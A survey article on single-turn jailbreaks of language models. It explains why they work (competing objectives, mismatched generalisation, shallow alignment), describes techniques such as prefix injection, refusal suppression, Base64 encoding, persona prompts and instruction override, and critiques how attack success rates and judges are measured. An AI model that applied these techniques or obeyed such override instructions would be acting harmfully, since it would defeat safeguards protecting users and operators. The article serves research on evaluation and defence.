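# Single-turn jailbreaks of language models and why content moderation tends to detect them

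## What a single-turn jailbreak is

A single-turn jailbreak is one message, sent without earlier conversation, that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The target is usually a chatbot or assistant built on a model such as GPT, Claude or Llama. Users of ChatGPT began sharing such messages on social media soon after its release in late 2022. Researchers have since published dozens of methods, and some succeed on more than nine requests in ten when the model has no other protection. But public chatbots often have content filters as well. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks against such filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* and found that nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter. They suggested that earlier studies had overestimated how well jailbreaks work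 in practice.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In a chat, the sequence usually begins with a system prompt, in which the operator (the company that runs the service) describes the assistant's purpose and how it should behave. The user's message follows, after a special marker. The model processes both as a single sequence. Training teaches it to give the system prompt priority, but no separate channel enforces that priority.

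A language model gets its abilities mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. They teach it to refuse by giving it example refusals to imitate, or by having people or other models compare its answers and then adjusting its parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. This safety training works well in ordinary use. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

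Still, safety training only changes the probabilities of a model's outputs. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that the model keeps its ability to write harmful text after this training, which only lowers the chance that the model uses it. They infer this from studies of reinforcement learning in general and do not test it directly, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) provides direct evidence for a similar claim. It compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. Base models, which have no safety training, also tend to continue safely if their answer begins with a standard refusal phrase. Training can therefore produce a model that looks safe by making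 those opening words likely and changing little else, which the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

It is less obvious why safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, since developers train on whole refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. In their idealised version, the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1 − ε. Training follows gradients, which measure how the output probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. At those later positions the gradient starts out below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters can move the model's raw scores, so the training signal shrinks as ε does. In the two Llama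 models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around one half, so the theorem describes a tendency in real models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a proposal to train models to assess a conversation before they commit to answering it, still treats alignment in current models as shallow.

### A formal definition

Xin and colleagues state the attacker's task in one line:

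find P such that Judge(LLM(P), G) = 1

Here P is the prompt, LLM(P) is the model's answer and G is the harmful goal. The judge, a person or another model, returns 1 if the answer is harmful and serves the goal, and 0 if not. The simplest prompt is a plain request for G. Safety training is meant to make that prompt fail, so the attacker looks for another.

Wei and colleagues classified each response as a refusal, an answer to the original request, or unclear, for example because the model misread a disguised request and wrote about something else. They did not grade answers for accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer on the right topic would count as a success.

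Many services add an input filter, which screens the message before it reaches the model, and an output filter, which screens the answer before it reaches the user. The one-line definition doesn't account for these filters, so a prompt can meet it even if a filter stops the attacker from getting the answer.

It also leaves open how the attacker finds P. With black-box access, an attacker can only send text and read the reply. With white-box access, the attacker can also use the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. *MEEA* (2025) describes a grey-box setting in between, where the attacker sees partial signals such as the probabilities of the model's responses. In practice, an attacker can combine these kinds of access by using an open model's gradients to construct a prompt and then sending that prompt to a closed model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) includes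 such transferred prompts in its black-box comparison of 19 attacks for this reason. It also requires the attacker to be the user, which excludes indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives in a document or web page.

Wei and colleagues add that the attacker is not allowed to change the system prompt or edit the message history. These limits matter because of shallow alignment. An attacker who could write the first words of the model's answer would have much less need for a clever message.

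### One turn or several

A single-turn jailbreak puts everything meant to mislead the model in one message, so a filter that reads the message can examine the whole attack. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where q_t is the attacker's latest message and H_{t−1} is the conversation before it. In a single-turn attack, H is empty. In a multi-turn attack, the messages build on each other. Early messages may set a harmless scene or draw out background, and the attacker makes the harmful request openly only after the model has gone along with the framing.

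Automated search makes the boundary between single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks harder to draw. In PAIR and TAP, two widely used methods, one language model writes a jailbreak, sends it to the target, and uses the reply to write a better version. TAP builds a tree of candidates this way and prunes the weak branches. The attacker sees a long exchange, but the target receives each candidate as if it were the first message. Researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. Luo and Han count TAP as single-turn and allow 80 queries per goal. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists PAIR as single-turn and notes that the target does not see the attack history. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, instead counts any attack that coordinates several lines of questioning towards one jailbreak as multi-turn, and treats TAP as the standard case of a branching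 attack.

An attack is better classified by what is in the target's context when it answers, because the model and most filters can act on nothing else. A search that sends hundreds of separate messages therefore counts as hundreds of single-turn attacks, and its success rate should be reported with the number of tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured several attacks, including Best-of-N, which submits random variations of the same request until one works. Against a Llama model with no added defence, Best-of-N succeeded on 11.3% of requests with one try and 89% with a hundred. Li and colleagues' objection still partly applies, because a provider that links conversations could notice the search, while a filter that reads one message at a time could not.

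An attacker can also turn a multi-turn jailbreak into a single message, which blurs the boundary between the two types. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model over several turns. For each conversation, the researchers removed the model's replies and put the attacker's messages, in order, into one prompt that asks for an answer to every item. They used three fixed layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and program code that holds the messages as data. A judge model scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.25 and above counted as successes, a threshold the team had fitted to the verdicts of two human experts. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

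| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code layout | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |

The paper's headline range, 70.6% to 95.9%, comes from the last column, which takes the highest score that any layout achieved for each conversation. This gives the single prompt three tries against the original's one. Individually, the layouts do worse than the original conversation in six of the twelve cases, or in ten if only answers with a full score of 1.0 count. The material was also favourable, since every conversation had already worked once. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that a multi-turn attack has to be delivered over several turns. One tactic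 in the collection, asking the model to continue from its own refusal, seems to require a real conversation. Yet of the 18 conversations that used it, ten scored high both as conversations and as single prompts, and only one fell from a high score to zero.

Ha and colleagues also ran the prompts through Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta. It classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the layout. Packing the attack into one message therefore made it somewhat easier to detect in every layout. The paper's claim that the compact form is better at evading filters is based on the best-of-three figure, 71.0%.

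Some attacks carried out over multiple turns can succeed with a single message. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest messages and replayed the rest unchanged in a new conversation. On average, the last half or so of the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. *PsychJail* (2026), which rewards its attacking model for early success, succeeded on the first turn for 63% to 71% of requests, depending on which of four small open models it attacked.

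Having more turns seems to help an attacker find the message that works. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an attacker that revises its approach after every reply had an 86% success rate over five turns, compared with 35% in one. Some of that difference may come from having five tries instead of one.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most explanations of why one message can be enough go back to *Jailbroken*, where Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes.

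They call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless on its own and training has penalised it for refusing such instructions. Refusals hardly ever follow this kind of opening in the text the model learned from, so the most likely continuation is now the harmful answer. A related technique, refusal suppression, forbids the words that refusals normally contain.

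Wei and colleagues tested prefix injection and refusal suppression on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety evaluations. When asked plainly, the model answered one request (3%). Prefix injection raised this to 22%, but only to 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Refusal suppression raised it to 25%, but the rate fell to 0% when the researchers reversed its rules. The sample is small, but the controls are good because each keeps the form of the attack and changes only the part that is supposed to make it effective.

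Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand inputs that its safety training did not teach it to refuse. This happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably included none. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests, compared with 3% for the smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the encoding, which made 91% of its results unclear.

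The paper therefore argues that larger models and more data will not solve the problem. The training method behind GPT-4 penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which builds in a trade-off between safety and the pretraining objective. Each new ability also lets the model understand another kind of input that safety training may have missed. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They say the same of filters, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

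They could confirm their two causes only indirectly, since GPT-4 and Claude are closed models. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) nevertheless still sorts attacks by their scheme, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to refine it by considering which domains of language a model's training covered. Shallow alignment explains part of the first cause, namely why an agreeable opening is so effective.

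Other additions come from researchers who look inside open models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations. Removing that direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, at an earlier point in the prompt.

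*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the harmfulness and refusal directions to compare attacks on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A well-known persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, which is roughly what one would expect from competing objectives. Disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both signals, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one, which fits mismatched generalisation. PAIR's rewritings fit neither cause so well, because the refusal signal was active and the harmfulness signal was not, yet the model still answered. With all three attacks, signs of harmfulness reappeared while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly with the coding disguise.

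This account may be too simple. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single direction that separated refusals from compliance well. The best one scored 0.727 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a measure that used all the activations scored about 0.85. Steering the model along the refusal direction also did not restore refusals. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when they rerouted information through the model (a correlation of 0.46). Suppressing safety features had no clear relation to success (−0.13), but the reported significance levels imply only about thirty cases, too few to rule one out.

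Developers also seem to have dealt with one of the two causes better than the other. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, but some other attack worked on each of the 32 requests. Luo and Han found a similar split on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Three famous persona prompts, with five tries per goal, succeeded on at most 1% of goals, while plain requests succeeded on 7% and 5% respectively. The best disguise succeeded on 98% and 60% with 36 tries, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests given the same number of tries. Luo and Han attribute the personas' failure to training against fixed characters. Training against a known character has to cover much less than training against every format in which someone could hide a request.

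### The four families

Instruction override tells the model to disregard its rules or adopt new ones. It mainly exploits competing objectives, since it sets instruction-following against refusal. Role-play presents the request as a part to act or a story to write, and exploits competing objectives by appealing to the model's helpfulness. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes this as a shift of objective from safety to completing the task. Obfuscated instructions hide the request in an encoding, another language or an unusual style, and mainly exploit mismatched generalisation. Optimised suffixes are strings found by a computer search and added to a request. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) explains that the best-known search, GCG, maximises the probability of an affirmative reply, so these suffixes belong mainly under competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation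 may also contribute, because safety training is unlikely to have covered such odd strings.

Real attacks often combine these techniques. The strongest prompt in Wei and colleagues' tests combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, and demands about style and format. It got harmful answers to 94% of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude v1.3. No single technique in it worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-4. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks, the combined prompt succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3.

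Shida and colleagues report the same effect on a newer open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where one technique alone had a reported success rate of 14.3% and a pair of techniques 71.4%. Adding a third technique to the best pair made no difference. They attribute the effect to mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training covers each technique alone but not combinations. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages appear to count the categories of harm in which an attack worked rather than the prompts. They used 70 prompts in seven categories, and every rate they give for a combination is an exact number of sevenths.

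## What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a judge classifies as harmful. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which evaluated attacks by ASR alone. In its tests, PAIR, which rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies, had an average ASR of about 50% across ten models. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured 10% for PAIR across six models. The two teams used different models and put different amounts of effort into the attack, and the version of PAIR that Hong and colleagues ran logged only one query per request. Their 10% also reflects very little jailbreaking,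 because the same six models answered 10.3% of the requests when asked plainly.

### The clean rate and what an attack adds

Hong and colleagues define a set of measures that separates these effects. Take a set S of harmful requests. For each request s, the researchers put the plain request to the model, then the version that the attack produces, and a judge labels each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Write Y₀(s) for the label of the plain request and Y₁(s) for the label under attack. Then:

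- Clean rate: C = (1/|S|) Σ Y₀(s)
- Attack success rate: ASR = (1/|S|) Σ Y₁(s)
- ASR lift: L = ASR − C
- Induced harmfulness: I = the share of requests with Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1
- Suppression: U = the share of requests with Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 0

The harmful answers a model gives under attack are the ones it would have given anyway (C), minus those the attack suppressed (U), plus those it induced (I). With each group expressed as a share of all prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) is C + I − U, and the lift is I − U.

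Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then under the same attack:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when asked plainly | 0 | 60 |
| Newly harmful under attack | 30 | 5 |
| No longer harmful under attack | 0 | 35 |
| Harmful answers under attack | 30 | 30 |
| ASR lift (points) | +30 | −30 |

An attack can have the same attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on two models but opposite effects. Model A refuses every plain harmful request but answers 30% of them when the attack is used. Model B answers 60% of the plain requests, so the attack halves its harmful answers, perhaps because the model can't follow the disguise.

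In Hong and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had nearly the same average ASR, at 38.9% and 39.4%. But when asked plainly, GPT-4.1 answered 12% of the requests and Llama answered 41%. The attacks therefore added about 27 percentage points for GPT-4.1, while making Llama slightly less harmful on average.

### Eleven models under twenty attacks

Hong and colleagues tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences on the same 100 harmful requests. They used six of the models through a provider's interface and ran the other five, all small open models, on their own. Sixteen of the attacks need only black-box access. The other four use a model's internals, so the researchers could run them only on those five models. Some attacks made several attempts, each in a new conversation with the target model. Including runs with no attack or no defence, the researchers tested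 1,662 compatible combinations of model, attack and defence and collected 166,200 answers.

The table gives the results without defences, in per cent. The middle columns are averages over the 16 black-box attacks, and the last two name the most successful of them.

| Model | Clean rate | Average ASR | Induced | Suppressed | Highest ASR | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 41.8 | GPTFuzzer |
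| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 36.0 | DRA |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 68.0 | CodeChameleon |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 38.9 | 31.7 | 4.8 | 94.0 | CodeChameleon |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26.0 | 46.1 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 86.0 | CodeChameleon |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 36.8 | 7.5 | 91.0 | DRA |
| Ministral 8B | 55.2 | 24.8 | 8.7 | 38.9 | 71.0 | GPTFuzzer |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 29.5 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 80.0 | GPTFuzzer |
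| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 90.0 | GPTFuzzer |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 5.9 | 97.0 | GPTFuzzer |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 52.0 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 85.0 | GPTFuzzer |

GPTFuzzer mutates existing jailbreak templates until one works. CodeChameleon presents the request as a coding task, and DRA has the model reassemble a request from disguised pieces.

A low ASR can come from limited ability as well as from good safety training. Ministral 8B has a lower average ASR than GPT-4.1, but it answered more than half of the requests when no attack was used. Its average fell to 24.8% because the attacks suppressed 38.9% of the answers. Suppression averaged 20.3% on the open models and 4.2% on the other six, and it was largest for attacks that disguise or split up the request. Hong and colleagues give examples in which a model answers the plain request but can't interpret the same request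 when it is written as code, ASCII art or reversed text.

The paper reports that the attacks produced new harmful answers at similar rates in both groups, 20.4% for the models behind an interface and 21.2% for the open models. These rates are shares of all requests, but an attack can only produce a new harmful answer where the model did not already give one. The open models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of requests without an attack, which left 64% that an attack could change, compared with about 90% for the models behind an interface. Dividing the reported rates by these shares gives roughly 33% for the open models and 23% for the others, so the open models were easier to jailbreak by this measure.

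### Averages, worst cases and repeated tries

A success rate averaged over attacks depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. Most fixed disguises almost never worked on GPT-5.2, while GPTFuzzer succeeded 41.8% of the time. Without that one attack, the model's average would fall from 4.7% to about 2.2%. Adding ten obsolete attacks to the test would make the model look even safer. The same problem affects comparisons between types of attack. On the models behind an interface, with defences in place, attacks that transform the prompt scored 2.3 points higher than attacks that use a language model to search for a prompt, but 1.7 points lower when CodeChameleon was excluded.

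An attacker can pick the best attack, so the highest ASR is a better guide to risk than the average. It can still understate the worst case, because different attacks may succeed on different requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted the requests on which a model withstood all 30 black-box attacks, some of them multi-turn. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 54.26% of the time overall, but it withstood all 30 attacks on only 6 of the 100 requests. None of the other four models did so on more than 4.

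This measure probably errs in the other direction, overstating how often a model fails. Ma and colleagues scored each attack with the judge that the attack's inventors had used, and a single wrong "success" on any of the 30 attacks counts a request as broken. If each judge wrongly reported success 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on about 79% of requests (1 − 0.95³⁰).

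An attack's success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Hong and colleagues allowed GPTFuzzer up to ten queries, stopping at the first success, but allowed CodeChameleon only one. Their table therefore compares attacks that had different numbers of tries.

Xu and colleagues propose three measures to supplement ASR. One, the transfer ratio, divides an attack's ASR on a new model by its ASR on the model it was built against. An attack called DrAttack had a ratio of 2.62 even though its ASR on the new models was only 11.4%, so a high ratio can simply mean that the attack did badly on the original model. Another, the concentration index, measures whether an attack's successes are spread over many models or come from a few. If αᵢ is the ASR on model i, the index is Σ(αᵢ/Σαⱼ)². For ten models, it ranges from 0.1, when the attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, when it works on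 only one. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so all of them were fairly general.

The third measure, stability, is the standard deviation of success, with lower values meant to indicate a more dependable attack. The paper appears to calculate this over ten pass-or-fail trials of each question. If so, an attack that fails all ten times gets a perfect score of 0, the same as one that always works. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR, at 66.6%, but was the least stable by this measure.

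Some attackers need only one method that works across a whole domain of harmful requests, known as a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost of finding one at $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, so the upper figure is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. They call their figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort.

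### Which requests the researchers use

The clean rate depends on which requests are tested. Hong and colleagues drew 300 from three public benchmarks, put them to 29 models without a jailbreak, and ranked them by how often the models appeared to comply. They kept the top 50 and the bottom 50, so that defences had room to lower compliance and attacks had room to raise it. This is a sensible design for comparing methods, but the resulting percentages are a poor guide to how models respond to harmful requests in general.

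In that first round, the models appeared to comply 89.3% of the time with the top 50 requests and 46.4% of the time with the bottom 50, an average of about 68%. In the main experiment, no model had a clean rate above 55.2% on the same 100 requests, and GPT-5.2 had 0%. The first round used a different set of models and averaged the verdicts of seven judges instead of using one. The paper doesn't report how much of the gap comes from the judges.

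Chance can also shift an ASR considerably when it is measured on a hundred requests. For a single attack with an ASR near 40%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. In the main run, GPTFuzzer scored 97% on Qwen3 8B and 90% on Llama 3.1 8B. Three repeat runs on the same requests averaged 93.7% and 100%, which reverses the order of the two models.

### How much the judge matters

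Hong and colleagues scored every answer with three automated judges. The main one, a GPT-4.1 mini model, receives only the answer and checks whether it contains potentially harmful content. The second, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, receives the answer and a description of the harmful behaviour to look for. The third searches the answer for phrases typical of refusals.

The researchers then tested how much the HarmBench judge's ratings depend on that description. They used saved answers from ABJAttack, in which an assistant model turns the harmful request into a character description for the target to analyse. The target was Qwen3 8B, and they repeated the attack with four different assistants. The HarmBench judge scored each answer twice, once with the full attack prompt as the description and once with the original request. The table shows the percentage of answers that each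 method rated harmful.

| Assistant model | HarmBench judge, given the attack prompt | HarmBench judge, given the original request | Main judge, given only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0 | 18.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8 | 6.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |

The same judge reading the same answers thus put the attack's success at 83% to 94% or at 3% to 18%. The high figures are less believable because a judge that receives the attack prompt may check whether the model did what the prompt asked, which was to analyse a character, or may react to harmful wording in the prompt itself. The low figures could also be wrong if the judge missed harmful material because the answer addressed a rewritten version of the request. Hong and colleagues did not have people label the answers, so we can't tell which figures are closest to the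 truth.

The answer-only judge is meant to keep the attack prompt from influencing the verdict. This departs from the formal definition of a jailbreak, in which the judge also receives the attacker's goal. Without the goal, the judge can count an answer as a success when it contains harmful content the attacker did not ask for. It can also miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the question.

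Even a single paper can be inconsistent about which prompt the judge should use. Xu and colleagues first define success by comparing the answer with the original harmful prompt, explaining that the jailbreak prompt is unsuitable because the attack may have greatly changed its form. But in their formula for ASR a few pages later, the judge receives the jailbreak prompt. Hong and colleagues' experiment shows that this choice alone can change the ASR by 71 to 87 points.

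### The attacker's assistant

The last column of the table also shows how the success rate changes with the assistant model when the attack, the target and the judge stay the same. ABJAttack succeeded on 27% of requests when Qwen3 8B wrote the prompts and on 61% when Vicuna-13B wrote them.

Vicuna is an old and fairly weak model, but its developers gave it little training in refusal, and it never refused to help with the attack. GPT-4o mini refused 12% of the time and GPT-5.2 14%, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. When they wrote a prompt, their success rates were nearly the same, at 50.0% and 48.8%. Willingness to help does not explain all the differences between models, since Qwen3 8B did worst and was also the target model.

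The assistants also succeeded on different requests. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 shared only 18 successes, and an attacker who tried all four assistants would have succeeded on 88% of the requests. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the assistant for most of their main experiment, so their figures for attacks of this kind may well understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

### When an answer is no use to the attacker

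The simplest judges only check for refusals. The phrase-matching judge in Hong and colleagues' study marks an answer as safe if it contains any string on a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal" and "is not", and as harmful otherwise. It therefore counts an off-topic answer to a misunderstood disguised request as a successful jailbreak if the answer contains none of those strings, and it marks full instructions as safe if the model adds that the activity is illegal. Hong and colleagues used this judge only as a check on the others.

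Ma and colleagues also found that an answer can count as a refusal without being safe. Their judge, a moderation model called Qwen3Guard, classified 80.76% of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as refusals but only 54.26% as safe. At least 26.5% of all the answers were therefore classified as refusals but not as safe, and a judge that checked only for refusals would have missed them. The paper explains that an answer can begin by refusing and then provide the harmful content anyway.

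Some judges are designed to assess whether the attacker got something usable. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) pairs 313 forbidden instructions with an automatic evaluator that looks for actionable harmful content. The HarmBench classifier similarly requires the harmful content to be unambiguous and more than minimal. But later studies often use a benchmark's questions without its scoring method. Ma and colleagues gave StrongREJECT's instructions to five recent models and had Qwen3Guard label the answers safe or unsafe. It labeled 96.67% of answers safe for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, and 58.33% for Grok 4.1 Fast. (All five scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the team used only 60 of the instructions.) An unsafe label in this test does not show that the answer would have helped anyone.

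Jailbroken answers are likely to be worse than ordinary ones, because the model has to decode a disguised request, stay in character or follow odd formatting rules while it works on the answer. In the extreme case, suppression, the model loses track of the task and its answer isn't harmful at all. A less confused model might give an on-topic answer that omits a step or gets one wrong, and most judges would count that as a success. Hong and colleagues also capped answers at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so their judges often saw only the opening of a long answer.

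Judging usefulness properly requires someone who knows the subject, and the automated judges in these studies do not test whether instructions would work. An ASR is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often an attack gives its user real help, provided that the judge misses few harmful answers. The HarmBench figures show that a judge may miss many.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, has built a benchmark that compares jailbreaks with plain requests. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Testers put a fixed set of harmful prompts to a system and grade the answers. They then apply jailbreak techniques to the same prompts, test the system again and report how far its grade has fallen.

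The design sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. Perturbations change the wording or spelling but keep the meaning, and this category also includes reusable strings found by automated search. Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented. Overt carriers tell the model to ignore its rules or play a part. Composition and ordering attacks assemble the request from pieces. Each prompt must belong to exactly one category. This should stop a test from filling up with well-known role-play templates, and it lets testers see whether a model has improved or only faced an easier mix of attacks.

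Maple and colleagues published no scores for any model. They explain that nobody had yet measured how reliable the judges are on each type of attack, so a model might appear weak only because the judge scored its responses wrongly. Their caution seems justified given what happened with ABJAttack.

The available scores come from an earlier version, v0.5, which used 1,200 plain prompts in twelve risk categories to set the baseline. Its main measure is the resilience gap, which MLCommons defines as the percentage of acceptable answers before the attack minus the percentage after it. A system that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points. The resilience gap equals ASR lift, because the share of acceptable answers is 100% minus the share of harmful ones. It also has the same weakness, since an attack that induces many harmful answers and suppresses just as many leaves no gap.

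According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems, so these results can't be compared model by model with anyone else's. The objection about judges also applies to these results.

### Single-turn and multi-turn rates

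In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models. The single-turn figures for the three Nova models are calculated from the report's multi-turn rates and the differences it gives between multi-turn and single-turn rates.

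| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

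Multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often than single prompts against some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, whose ASR rose by 55 points. The three Amazon models were far more vulnerable to single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all 15 models, but single prompts succeeded against it about a third of the time. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn score does not reliably predict how well a model will resist attacks in a longer conversation.

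Their data support that conclusion but don't show what causes the difference. The single-turn prompts and the multi-turn attacks came from different collections, so one collection may have suited a given model's weaknesses better. Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because they had worked before, and took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They also don't subtract a clean rate, so it's unclear how many of the Nova models' harmful answers needed a jailbreak. The unit of counting also differs. The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that worked, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

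GPT-5.2's single-turn attack success rate of 4.74% is almost the same as the 4.7% that Hong and colleagues found. The two figures come from different prompts and judges, so the match is probably a coincidence. Ma and colleagues, who included multi-turn attacks, found that almost 46% of GPT-5.2's answers were not safe.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts, content filters or other controls that a finished product might add. Their figures, like Hong and colleagues' results without defences, measure how often an attack gets past a model's own safety training.

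## Instructions that override other instructions

Most finished products give the model a system prompt, which Cisco left out of its tests. The model reads the operator's rules, the user's message and any web page it has opened as one sequence, and only its training determines which it follows when they conflict. An attacker can therefore add an instruction to disregard the earlier ones, and the model sometimes complies.

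### The 2022 demonstrations

Riley Goodside, a data scientist, made this weakness widely known in September 2022. He asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told the model to ignore its directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when his prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks and told the model to keep translating. Within days, Twitter users had made a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot reveal its instructions in the same way.

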